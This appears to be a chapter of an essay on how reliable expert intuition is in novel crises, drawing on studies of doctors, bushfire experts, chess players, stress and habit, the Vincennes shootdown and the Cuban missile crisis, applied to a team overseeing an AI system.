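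An example with invented figures shows how far this can mislead her. She starts by putting the chance of an intruder at 20 percent, then reads four log entries, each twice as likely to appear with an intruder as without one. If the entries come from four independent sources, the chance rises to 80 percent. If they all repeat a reading from one monitor, only the first counts, and it rises to 33 percent. The entries can fit the same story either way, so she may feel equally sure. Independent sources also tend to disagree about details, so the repeated reading may well produce the neater story. Her colleagues are then likely to believe her too readily, because people present such judgments more assertively than they should.

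### Doctors on easy and hard cases

In 2013, Meyer and colleagues measured how closely doctors' confidence matches their accuracy. They asked 118 general internists in the United States, recruited from an online community, to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case came in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage, the doctors listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence in them from 0 to 10.

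The doctors correctly diagnosed 55.3 percent of the easier cases and 5.8 percent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of ten. The more confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so those who were confidently wrong were less likely to discover their mistake.

But the doctors did ask for more reference materials on the harder cases. Perhaps they sensed that a case was unusual and still rated their answer highly, as one would expect if recognizing an unusual case and judging one's own answer are separate abilities. The study is limited because it used only four cases and the doctors could not question or examine a patient. It is still good evidence that a doctor's confidence can stay high when her knowledge is of little help.

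The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall, but the John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* explains that this was because they gave more right answers and were rightly confident about those. When they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts. In an unprecedented crisis, the duty team most needs to know when its expert is wrong, and it is unlikely to be able to tell from her confidence.

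### Invented terms

Feeling like an expert can also make people claim knowledge that nobody could have. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested this in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). In one of their experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. The researchers had made up three of the terms: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about these three, regardless of how much they actually knew.

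Participants may have claimed to know fictitious terms because they wanted to look clever, so the researchers warned another group of 49 that some terms on a list would be fictitious. Those who considered themselves experts still claimed more familiarity with the fictitious terms than others did. In a further experiment, some participants took an easy geography quiz, others a hard one, and the rest none. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable about American geography, and they then claimed to know more about places that do not exist.

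Most of these participants were not professional experts. A later paper, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), separated knowing a subject from feeling that one knows it. Across 17 studies, people who actually knew more claimed less false knowledge, though this protection was modest, according to the newsletter of the journal that published the paper (OBHDP, 2024). The senior member's knowledge should therefore help her a little. But a long run of easy incidents might work against it, as the easy quiz did, by making her feel expert about systems she has never dealt with.

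People with a moderate amount of knowledge may be the most prone to overconfidence. *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence* (Lackner et al., 2024) measured overconfidence by how often people gave a wrong answer when they could have answered "I don't know", and found that it peaked at intermediate levels of knowledge about science. When an AI system starts doing something new, even the people who built it may have only intermediate knowledge of that behaviour.

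### One fire, two predictions

*Knowledge partitioning* (Lewandowsky and Kirsner, 2000) found that the Australian bushfire experts mentioned earlier were usually accurate but made large errors when wind and slope worked against each other. Fires tend to spread with the wind and uphill, so they are hardest to predict when a light wind blows downhill. In a second experiment, the experts gave contradictory answers to the same physical problem when it was presented in two different ways.

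*Competing Strategies in Categorization* (Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths, 2000) reports that experts with 15 or more years of experience made opposite predictions about the same fire depending on how it was described. When the fire was described as one that crews had to bring under control, they expected it to move downhill with the wind. When it was described as a back burn, which firefighters light to starve the main fire of fuel, they expected it to move uphill against the wind. The two predictions could not both be right. The description made no such difference to novices' predictions.

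The experts had learned a shortcut that usually works. Wind drives most of the fires that crews have to control, while crews light back burns where the slope will probably carry the burn towards the main fire. A fire's label therefore predicts its direction fairly well, so experts who rely on it have little reason to doubt it. They had also studied the physics of fire, so they knew enough to notice the contradiction.

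Explaining the physics again might not have helped. Lewandowsky and colleagues taught laboratory volunteers a simplified version of the task. Volunteers who started with a diagram of how wind and slope combine learned to use both. Those who saw the diagram after learning the shortcut kept using the shortcut, and with long practice even some of the successful learners drifted back to it. *Expertise in the management of bushfires* (Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues, 1997) reported more success with visual aids during training and proposed a computer display that would make the neglected variables harder to overlook.

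The duty team could use the same method to test a confident prediction. It could give the logs to two qualified colleagues who have not heard about the incident, telling one that the logs concern a security breach and the other that they concern a software fault. If the two make opposite predictions, they are probably responding to what they were told. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both might be making the same mistake.

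### Experts who decline to answer

Klein has a more favourable impression of experts' self-knowledge because the experts he has studied seem less prone to overconfidence. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A forecaster knows that someone in another region understands the weather there better, and a structural engineer knows when a question needs a chemical engineer or a structural engineer who works with different materials.

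This does not contradict the evidence about doctors and fire experts. A forecaster can decline a question without examining how sure she feels, because she knows where her job ends and who does the neighbouring one. That helps her avoid questions that plainly belong to somebody else, but it helps less when a question looks like part of her own job, as the back burn did to the fire experts. Kahneman and Klein give no figures for how often such experts decline, so the claim rests on Klein's experience of them.

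Kahneman and Klein associate experts' restraint in judging matters outside their experience with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. They contrast these experts with finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, whose confidence in short-term judgments, where they get good feedback, can carry over to long-term ones.

Some AI work has the features that encourage restraint. Engineers who train AI systems get quick feedback, share standard measurements, and have to answer for the cost of a failed run. Security staff have established procedures and outside specialists to call. On Klein's account, both groups should be fairly good at recognizing a question outside their expertise.

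People who judge whether a system is pursuing an unintended goal are in a worse position. As explained earlier, they often get no feedback, and they have no settled method. They may also have no better expert to ask, since the system's developers probably know it best already. Admitting that nobody knows is harder than recommending a colleague, though some people in the field, such as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, do talk openly about having been surprised. All this is inferred from Klein's list of features, and a study of how often AI specialists decline questions would be better evidence.

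### What a sense of strangeness is worth

Most of the evidence that experts notice anomalies comes from interviews about particular incidents, such as the fire officer who left a burning house before its floor collapsed. An officer is more likely to remember that house than the ones he left unnecessarily. The interviews therefore show that experts can notice anomalies, but not how often they are right when something feels strange.

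That depends heavily on how common truly new situations are. Suppose that one alarm in 50 is truly novel, and that an expert flags 80 percent of the novel alarms as strange but also 10 percent of the ordinary ones. These figures are invented, but they describe someone with real skill. Out of 1,000 alarms, she would produce these results:

| | Flagged as strange | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
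| Novel | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms she flagged, or about 14 percent, are novel. The other 98 are ordinary alarms, which are so common that wrongly flagging 10 percent of them produces far more flags than the novel alarms do. If she caught all 20 novel alarms, the novel share of her flags would rise only to 17 percent. If she caught 16 but wrongly flagged 2 percent of the ordinary alarms instead of 10, it would rise to 45 percent.

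Few people would guess 14 percent, and professional training may not help much. The earliest study in Kahneman's tradition, from 1969, found that expert statisticians, including two textbook authors, chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports a survey of 553 doctors, nurses and physician assistants, who overestimated how likely patients were to have a disease both before and after seeing a test result. For a new kind of AI behaviour, nobody knows what probability to start from.

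The expert's flag is still valuable. It raises the chance that the alarm is novel from 2 percent to 14 percent, which easily justifies an hour of a colleague's time or a step the team can reverse, such as cutting the system's access to one server. Whether it justifies a more disruptive step depends on the stakes. Suppose the step would prevent the harm if the alarm is novel and achieve nothing if it is ordinary. At 14 percent, the step is worth taking if the harm would be more than about seven times as bad as the disruption, because the team would take the step about seven times for every harm it prevented. Without the flag, the harm would have to be more than 50 times as bad.

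A second opinion could settle many of these cases, but only if it is independent. If an equally skilled expert whose mistakes were unrelated to the first expert's examined the 114 flagged alarms, she would flag about 13 of the novel ones and 10 of the ordinary ones. More than half of the alarms that both experts flagged would then be novel. If she instead deferred to the first expert, that share would stay at 14 percent.

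The base rate of novel incidents also changes as a crisis develops. Once a team has ruled out the usual explanations, perhaps one in five of the remaining incidents is novel, and the same expert's flag would be right about two times in three. A team that has learned from false alarms to ignore her flags could therefore be making a serious mistake by the third hour of a real incident.

Her feeling that nothing is strange is only partly reassuring. In the table, just four of the 886 alarms she did not flag are novel, but in those four something new looked ordinary to her. If a new kind of behaviour leaves familiar traces, she may miss it far more often than 20 percent of the time. The team can estimate her real rates only by recording each alarm she flags, investigating a sample of those she does not, and noting what each turned out to be.

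## What stress and lack of time do to expert decisions

An expert who senses that something is strange still has to find out what it is, and in a crisis she may have to do so quickly and under stress. Lack of time cuts her thinking short. Stress usually accompanies it, but may change what she does even when she has time to spare. The crew at Three Mile Island had two hours to find the leak, so lack of time can't be the main reason they missed it for so long.

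### Grandmasters in a hurry

Chess is well suited to studying time pressure because the same people play both slow and fast games, and computers much stronger than any human can grade every move. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared leading grandmasters' slow games, which allowed about three minutes per move, with their rapid games, which allowed less than 30 seconds. They generally counted a move as a blunder if the computer rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid games, according to *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet's reply to their 2003 paper.

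Chabris and Hearst called the difference in blunders substantial and concluded that looking ahead matters more than recognition theorists had claimed. Gobet thought the same figures could just as well support recognition. The players had less than a sixth of their usual thinking time, yet they made only 36.5 percent more blunders, or fewer than two extra per 1,000 moves. He argued that they should have got much worse if their strength came mainly from looking ahead.

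Researchers had already disagreed in the same way about the world champion Garry Kasparov. Gobet and Herbert Simon reported in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* that Kasparov played only slightly worse when he faced half a dozen grandmasters at once, with little time for each move. His performance fell from a rating of 2,750 to 2,646. Critics answered that a drop of that size would have moved the best player in the world down to about 60th place. Both descriptions are accurate, because Kasparov played clearly worse with less time to think but was still far better than almost anyone else.

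Gobet also objected that Chabris and Hearst had counted only large blunders, while top players lose more games through small errors. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) included errors of every size. They compared 20 grandmasters' slow and blitz games at a Dutch tournament, using only pairs of games between the same two opponents.

| | Slow games | Blitz games |
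|---|---|---|
| Average time available per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Moves for which the computer found a better one | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of those errors | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss over all moves | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

Eighteen of the 20 grandmasters did worse in blitz. On average, their blitz moves were about as inaccurate as those of the losing side in slow games, which lost 0.39 pawns per move. But even in blitz, the computer couldn't improve on 73 percent of their moves. Both defenders and critics of intuition can cite these results, since grandmasters play well in seconds but noticeably better when they have minutes.

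### First ideas and second thoughts

A 2012 experiment by Moxley and colleagues, which Vidulich and Tsang describe, measured how much chess players gain from thinking about a position. Players had five minutes to find the best move and said their thoughts aloud, so the researchers could compare the first move each player mentioned with the final choice. Both the stronger group (average rating 2,194) and the weaker group (1,836) improved on their first ideas, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first move in 73 percent of easy positions but only 22 percent of difficult ones.

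This may help explain why the handball players in Gigerenzer's example did worse after reflection. If the scenes they saw were like easy chess positions, their first idea was usually right, and more thought mostly gave them a chance to abandon it. An unprecedented problem is more likely to resemble a difficult position, where even strong players usually changed their minds.

Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, doubt that the first moves in Moxley's experiment were pure intuition, because players often spend a couple of minutes taking in a position before proposing a move. They showed positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the world's best, and asked which side was ahead and by how much. Differences in skill accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the players' errors. This is good evidence that experts can understand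 a whole position very quickly. But the positions came from ordinary games between experts, and judging who is ahead is easier than deciding what to do.

### Fast by choice and fast by necessity

In ordinary games, decisions that take longer can be worse because they are harder, not because of the extra thinking. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, examined more than 215,000 moves by professional chess players and found that the longer a player took over a move, the less likely it was to be the best one, even after adjusting for several measures of the position's difficulty. They think this is probably because players take longer over moves they personally find difficult, which those measures don't fully capture. Players with more time left on the clock also tended to choose better moves, which would be odd if thinking made decisions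 worse.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found a similar pattern in online games with three minutes per player. Players blundered more often on moves they had spent longer on. But they blundered less often when they had more time left, and the benefit was relatively larger for higher-rated players.

Vidulich and Tsang distinguished fast moves made under time pressure from other fast moves in 11 world championship chess matches. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. Players averaged more than six minutes a move between moves 11 and 20, but less than two minutes just before the deadline, when they made more errors. After the deadline, when they received more time, they slowed down and made fewer errors. For most of the game, moves made in under a minute were more accurate than slower ones, but in the last five moves before the deadline they were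 less accurate.

The likely explanation is that champions with plenty of time move quickly when they see what to do, but time pressure forces them to move quickly even when they don't. The evidence is imperfect because players can also think during their opponent's turn, so some moves that look instant may have taken several minutes of thought.

The duty team should ask why its senior member answered quickly. If she could have taken longer and knows this kind of problem well, her speed is a fairly good sign that she recognized it. If she answered because the hour was nearly over, her speed is no evidence that she did. Unlike chess players, the team also doesn't know how much time it has. If it assumes it has five minutes when it has an hour, it may waste the other 55.

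### From goals to habits

Researchers who study stress distinguish goal-directed action from habit. A goal-directed action is something people do because they want its result. A habit is a response to a familiar cue, and people may keep doing it after they stop wanting the result.

Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, tested whether stress makes people act more out of habit. They recruited 80 students and asked half of them to hold a hand in ice water for up to three minutes while a stranger watched and a camera filmed them. The others used warm water, with no stranger or camera. Twenty minutes later, when the stress hormone cortisol was high in the first group, everyone learned a simple task, which was to choose repeatedly between two symbols on a screen. In some rounds, one symbol often brought a sip of chocolate milk, and in others, one often brought orange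 juice.

Each student then ate either chocolate pudding or oranges until they wanted no more. Someone full of oranges now had little reason to choose the orange juice symbol. When the students repeated the task, the researchers withheld both the milk and the juice, so nobody could discover by tasting a drink that they no longer wanted it. The students had to remember what each symbol led to and consider whether they still wanted it.

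The unstressed students stopped favouring the symbol for the food they were tired of, while the stressed students kept choosing it as often as the other one. The stressed students had learned the task just as well, but only 28 percent could say correctly which symbols brought which drinks, compared with 58 percent of the unstressed students. The results cover 60 students, after the researchers excluded 13 who disliked one of the foods and seven who never learned the task.

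Schwabe, Tegenthoff and colleagues later suggested, in *Simultaneous Glucocorticoid and Noradrenergic Activity Disrupts the Neural Basis of Goal-Directed Action* (2012), that the shift toward habit happens when stress hormones such as cortisol act together with noradrenaline, a chemical messenger the body releases when alarmed. In a 2013 review, *Stress and multiple memory systems*, Schwabe and Wolf describe the shift as generally adaptive. That makes sense, since someone in danger often does better to act on a well-learned response than to stop and reconsider what she wants.

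Stress may also affect how much risk people take. In 2016, Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined the results of many laboratory experiments in which people made uncertain choices after a stressful experience. Stressed people took more risks and pursued rewards more, which made their decisions worse in tasks where caution worked better. The average effect was small. If the duty team's practised response is to shut a system down, habit would push the team to do that in a crisis, but stress might make it more willing to risk letting the system run.

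### Threatened groups

In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that groups and organizations under threat take in less information, leave decisions to fewer people and rely on what they have practised most. They called this threat rigidity. They expected it to help when the threat was familiar and to do harm when conditions had fundamentally changed. In an unprecedented AI crisis, a duty team that behaved this way would defer more to its senior member when that person's experience was least relevant.

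Staw and colleagues based their thesis on earlier research and did not test it in a new experiment. The thesis also doesn't describe every group. The firefighters at the pumping station brought more people into their decisions. They had time to talk, though, so a group may become rigid mainly when it is both threatened and rushed.

### The airliner and the Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes was under stress and short of time when it shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing everyone on the plane. The American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had reason to expect an attack by Iranian F-14 fighters. Someone on the ship identified the airliner as an F-14, and others then reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's recordings showed that the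 plane was climbing and sending out a civilian identification signal. The captain had only a few minutes after the plane took off to decide whether to fire.

Kahneman and Klein call the shooting a catastrophic failure of expert decision making and note that the Vincennes was one of the most technologically advanced ships in the Navy. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to misread their data. If so, the crew made a fixation error like the one at Three Mile Island, but much faster.

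Part of the error may have a less psychological explanation. During the incident, the number that first identified the airliner on the ship's displays was reassigned to another aircraft, which was descending. A crew member who looked up the old number would have got an accurate reading, but for that other aircraft. Because the crew faced a confusing display, little time and a battle all at once, nobody can say how much each contributed to the error.

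### Students and professionals

It is uncertain how far the results from students apply to an experienced duty team. The students' habit was about half an hour old and concerned drinks, while an engineer's habits come from years of real incidents and are right more often. She may also find an emergency less stressful than a newcomer would. But stronger habits may be harder to interrupt.

The order of events is a more serious limitation, because Schwabe and Wolf stressed the students before teaching them the task, and cortisol was still high when the test began. The experiment therefore can't separate an effect on how the students learned from an effect on how they later acted. A professional normally learns her job in calm conditions and meets stress afterwards, so only an effect on how people act would matter to her. The experiment makes that effect plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

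The chess results come from professionals, but they concern time pressure more than fear. Lack of time made even the best players in the world noticeably worse, although every chess position is made of familiar pieces. An expert in an unprecedented crisis can rely less on recognition, so her decisions probably suffer more when she can't think things through.

If pressure pushes people towards practised responses, most organizations will see little harm in it, because most incidents are familiar and the practised response to them is quick and usually correct. But people can't predict from a good record in familiar incidents when that response will fail, as was the case at Three Mile Island.

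### Training against pressure

Training can change how people behave under pressure. After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. As part of it, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams of naval officers to change how they worked together when the strain increased, for example by passing on information before anyone asked for it. In simulated operations, these teams improved and did better than teams without the training.

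This is encouraging because the participants were professionals and the training was in teamwork, which a team can use even on a problem it has never seen. But the officers were still doing a familiar kind of task. The training may have left them more attention for judging the situation without making them better at judging unfamiliar ones.

Individuals can also learn when to slow down. Vidulich and Tsang cite research on surgeons that treats the ability to switch from automatic to careful work as a hallmark of expertise. But the surgeon has to notice that the operation is no longer routine, and practice on typical cases may not teach that. They also cite an analysis of the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, whose pilots had 26,000 flying hours between them but did not recognize that their approach was outside the safety limits. The analysts suggested that the pilots' training and experience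 had prepared them for typical events but poorly for others.

Organizations can at least choose which responses their staff practise. Dunn's rule for nuclear operators would have protected the core even if the operators had misunderstood what was happening. Similarly, a duty team could practise cutting a system's outside connections whenever they can't explain what the system is doing. If stress makes people fall back on habit, that habit would give them time to think, though false alarms would still disrupt service for customers.

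## Deliberation and first reactions in the Cuban missile crisis

A practised response can give a team time, but that helps only if people use the time to improve on their first reaction. The best-known evidence that they can comes from October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy and his advisers spent most of a week deciding what to do about Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Nobody had ever bombed another nuclear power's missiles, so they had no earlier case from which to predict the result. On the first day most of them leaned towards bombing the sites. By the end of the week Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet Union later withdrew the missiles without a war.

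The roughly 15 advisers became known as the ExComm, short for Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Kennedy secretly taped most of their meetings, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *The Day Nuclear War Almost Broke Out*. Scholars have had access to the tapes since 1997 (Schwarz, 2013, *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*). The tapes are unusually good evidence about first reactions because the speakers did not yet know how the crisis would end.

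### Tuesday, 16 October

Kennedy learned of the missiles from U-2 spy plane photographs at breakfast time and called a meeting for 11:45. The table is based on the transcripts of that meeting and another that evening.

| Adviser | What he favoured on 16 October |
|---|---|
| Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense | A wide air strike before the missiles were ready to fire, or none at all; by evening, he was also offering a blockade |
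| General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A wide surprise strike, but no invasion yet |
| Dean Rusk, Secretary of State | Either a quick strike or a slower build-up of diplomatic pressure |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | A strike on the missile sites only, with a diplomatic plan in reserve |
| Douglas Dillon, Secretary of the Treasury | A quick strike without warning |
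| Lyndon Johnson, Vice President | A strike, if the commanders agreed |
| Robert Kennedy, Attorney General and the President's brother | Possibly an invasion |
| George Ball, Under Secretary of State | No clear choice, but he feared the results of a surprise attack |

In the transcript of the morning meeting (John F. Kennedy Library, *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*), the President sounds as if he has already decided to strike the missile sites. "We're certainly going to do number one", he told the group, referring to that strike. He left open only whether to bomb the airfields as well, or to invade. Bundy asked whether he had definitely ruled out diplomacy.

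When the group met again at 6:30, McNamara described a course between diplomacy and attack, according to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*. The United States would watch Cuba openly from the air, stop more offensive weapons from arriving by sea, and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made a hostile move. Later that evening, he said the idea did not seem very acceptable, "but wait until you work on the others."

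McNamara's main complaint was that nobody had thought about what would happen after a strike. Even the smallest one would take 50 to 100 aircraft sorties and would miss some of the missiles. "What kind of a world do we live in?" he asked. He wanted the State and Defense departments to write down the options and their likely consequences that night, including both views wherever they disagreed. Ball compared a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor and said that destroying the missiles would be only the beginning.

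Historians disagree about what Robert Kennedy wanted. Sheldon Stern, who was the Kennedy Library's historian for more than 20 years and knows the tapes well, calls him "a hawk from the start" in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*. Stern quotes him as saying that they should just get into a war and get it over with. In the library's own transcript, Robert Kennedy is more tentative and asks whether that would be the argument if they were going to get into a war at all. Stern's reading is still more likely, because Robert Kennedy also suggested staging an incident to justify going into Cuba.

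### From a strike to a blockade

Opinion among Kennedy's advisers moved quickly but unevenly. In a paper dated 17 October, reproduced with *Memorandum by Director of Central Intelligence McCone* (McCone, 1962), CIA director John McCone proposed warning the Soviet and Cuban leaders and then launching a massive strike if they did not act at once. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy to look for a peaceful solution first. In *Gambling with Armageddon*, Sherwin (2020) thinks this advice gave Kennedy a blueprint, since he moved away from the air strike within 48 hours and later took nearly all the steps Stevenson had suggested. By 18 October Kennedy and many of his advisers were leaning towards a blockade, according to History News Network's *Was Robert Kennedy Really the Dove*. Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October.

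Several arguments favoured the blockade. McNamara thought that any attack on Cuba would almost certainly bring a Soviet military response somewhere in the world. The planned strike also kept growing, because the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit aircraft, airfields and air defences too, which might take 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days. Kennedy saw that a strike of that size would leave little reason not to invade. A blockade was a smaller step that gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider, and Kennedy could still order a strike later. The moral argument against a surprise attack is famous but probably mattered less than people assume. In his memoir *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) claimed that the group spent more time on it in the first five days than on anything else, but Stern found that it was not one of the main themes on the tapes.

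In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that his advisers had frequently changed their views over five or six days (The American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). If they had had to act in the first 24 hours, he said, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did." He added that some members of Congress had suggested a different course when they first saw the evidence, but would probably have reached the same conclusion as his advisers after five days of discussion.

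### Whether deliberation made the difference

Kennedy was speaking after a success, and he had good reason to present it as the result of careful thought. The events of that week support his view only if first reactions favoured a strike, if discussion rather than new information changed them, and if a strike would have been worse.

Most first reactions favoured a strike, but the alternative of a blockade appeared almost as early. Taylor mentioned a blockade in the morning, to follow the bombing, and McNamara proposed one instead of bombing less than seven hours after the first meeting was due to start. The group needed the following days mainly to compare the options and agree. An adviser forced to decide on Tuesday night could have chosen the blockade, though Kennedy is probably right that most advisers would not have.

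The effect of discussion is harder to separate from that of new information. On Tuesday morning Kennedy doubted that he could wait two weeks. That evening General Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, told him that the missiles would probably not all be ready for two weeks, although one might be ready much sooner. The Joint Chiefs had heard at ten that morning that an all-out effort could make the missiles operational within 24 hours, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*. The longer estimate may have made waiting seem less dangerous. New photographs were also due every day, and the planners revised their estimates of how many aircraft they would need as they worked.

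The reasons Kennedy later gave for the blockade did not depend on new photographs. Everyone in the room knew on Tuesday that the Soviet Union might retaliate and that bombing would miss some targets, and McNamara and Ball made them think about those facts. Discussion seems to deserve a good part of the credit for the change from bombing to a blockade, though nobody can say how much.

The group also used the time to check its evidence. Bundy kept asking Carter how he knew what the missiles were, since a bad guess would be catastrophic. McNamara had spent part of Tuesday afternoon trying to prove that they were not medium-range missiles, and failed. The successful anaesthetists in Rudolph's study tested their diagnoses in much the same way.

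### What the group did not know

A strike looks far more dangerous today than it did to most of the people in the room. On Tuesday evening one of them remarked that there was no sign of troops protecting the missiles. Taylor answered that there were at least tents, and another speaker, probably McNamara, said it looked as if you could walk across the fields to the vehicles. The Soviets planned to send some 50,000 military personnel, according to an article in The New York Review of Books, and the forces that arrived were much larger than the Americans believed. They also had tactical nuclear weapons, meant for short-range use in battle. The invasion McNamara mentioned, with 90,000 to 150,000 or more Americans, might therefore have started a nuclear war on the beaches.

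The group did not know these facts, so they cannot have been its reason for choosing the blockade. They make the choice look better than the group's reasoning alone would justify, but they do not prove that a strike would have ended in disaster. Kennedy might have stopped after bombing the missile sites. Dillon made a case for a quick strike that nobody can test now. He argued that a strike, with a statement that the United States would go no further, would give the Soviet leaders a chance to back down, whereas a public confrontation might force them to fight.

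The blockade was dangerous too. It gave up surprise and allowed work on the missiles to continue. It also brought American warships into contact with Soviet submarines. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on one of the submarines, is credited with preventing the launch of a nuclear torpedo.

A strike was still probably the worse choice, even given what the group knew in 1962. If the blockade failed, Kennedy could take stronger action, but he could not take back a strike that had killed Soviet soldiers. That argument is most useful to people who know they may be badly wrong about the other side, and this group had reason to know it. Kennedy admitted on Tuesday that they had misjudged what Khrushchev would do in Cuba, and McCone was the only senior official they could name who had expected the missiles. The State Department's Soviet specialists disagreed about whether Khrushchev thought he was taking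 a serious risk.

President Kennedy had trouble seeing the matter from Khrushchev's side. On Tuesday morning he asked about the American missiles in Turkey, and someone told him there were about 15. That evening he said the Soviet deployment in Cuba was as if the United States had suddenly put a lot of such missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddam dangerous". Someone, probably Bundy, replied that the United States had done so.

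### Saturday, 27 October

Five days after Kennedy's speech, the ExComm again had to decide within hours. A Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. The ExComm had agreed earlier in the week to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, and some members now wanted to do so. Khrushchev had also publicly offered to remove his missiles if the United States removed the ones in Turkey. *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) contains Bundy's own transcription of the tapes of that day's meetings.

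Kennedy held back from retaliating and wanted to accept the trade of American missiles in Turkey for Soviet missiles in Cuba. Almost everyone else resisted it, and Robert Kennedy led the opposition, according to History News Network's article. McNamara, who had introduced the blockade eleven days earlier, said they needed to "really escalate" and have a government ready for Cuba after sending in 500 aircraft. A smaller group met the President in the Oval Office that evening and agreed to offer the trade in secret. Robert Kennedy then told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would be removed once the crisis was over, according to Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The next day, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

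This counts against the claim that deliberation corrects first reactions. If the first week had taught the advisers to prefer the cautious option, they no longer preferred it by that Saturday. The stress of that day may have moved them back towards force, as the research on stress would suggest, but they had also had days to think about Turkey, which came up at the first meeting. Kennedy made his most important concession in a few hours, although most of his advisers opposed it. The earlier discussions may have prepared him for it, but they had not persuaded the others.

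The administration kept the trade secret, and the public learned of it only from Robert Kennedy's memoir in 1969. Until then, the obvious lesson of the crisis was that the Soviet Union gives way when a president stands firm. In Hogarth's terms, the crisis was a wicked learning environment for everyone who did not know about the trade.

### Kennedy's caution, the group's procedure, or luck

Stern gives Kennedy most of the credit. Stern's case is strong for 27 October, when Kennedy stood almost alone. Schlesinger (1999), in *Foreword*, likewise says Kennedy consistently rejected the Joint Chiefs' advice. Kennedy's caution explains less about 16 October, when he began the day certain that he would bomb. By the evening he preferred the smallest strike and told the others not to let the Chiefs "knock us out on this one", but he was still choosing between kinds of attack. He seems to have been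 more cautious than his advisers, but to have needed time before his caution affected his choice.

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop examining their plans. One of his main examples was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba by exiles that Kennedy approved in 1961. Janis thought many of the same people did better in the missile crisis because of the way the group worked. Kennedy had encouraged them to question everything, split them into smaller groups and let them meet without him.

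Janis wrote before the tapes were public, so he relied on memoirs. Robert Kennedy had claimed that the President deliberately missed meetings so that people would speak freely. Stern found that the President missed sessions only when he was campaigning outside Washington, which he did to keep the crisis secret. Other critics have questioned the comparison with the Bay of Pigs. The organizational psychologist Roderick Kramer argued in 1998 that the President's mistake there came more from political calculation than from a wish for harmony.

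The tapes offer Janis some support. After Kennedy had apparently left on Tuesday evening, McNamara spoke more bluntly and said he did not think Cuba was a military problem at all. He also went through the blockade in detail. Kennedy's absences may have helped the discussion, even if he did not intend them to. But the same procedures did not produce good advice on 27 October.

Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missiles, thought the peaceful ending was "plain dumb luck". Sherwin (2020), in *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes him with approval but also credits Kennedy for rejecting the Joint Chiefs' plan. Acheson had a motive to say this, since the President had ignored his advice and then succeeded, but many historians have come to a similar view. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*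 reports that recent overviews tend to treat the crisis as both a stroke of luck and a near-catastrophe. Acheson could be right that luck kept the blockade from ending in war even if Kennedy was right to spend the week deliberating, because luck cannot explain why the group gave up the air strike.

### What one case can support

The missile crisis shows that experienced people facing something new can abandon a confident first reaction within days by asking about consequences they had overlooked, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Kennedy pointed out in the December interview that his advisers had also been unanimous about Cuba in 1961, and wrong. He had been in office for almost three months when the Bay of Pigs invasion began, so lack of time was not the obvious problem.

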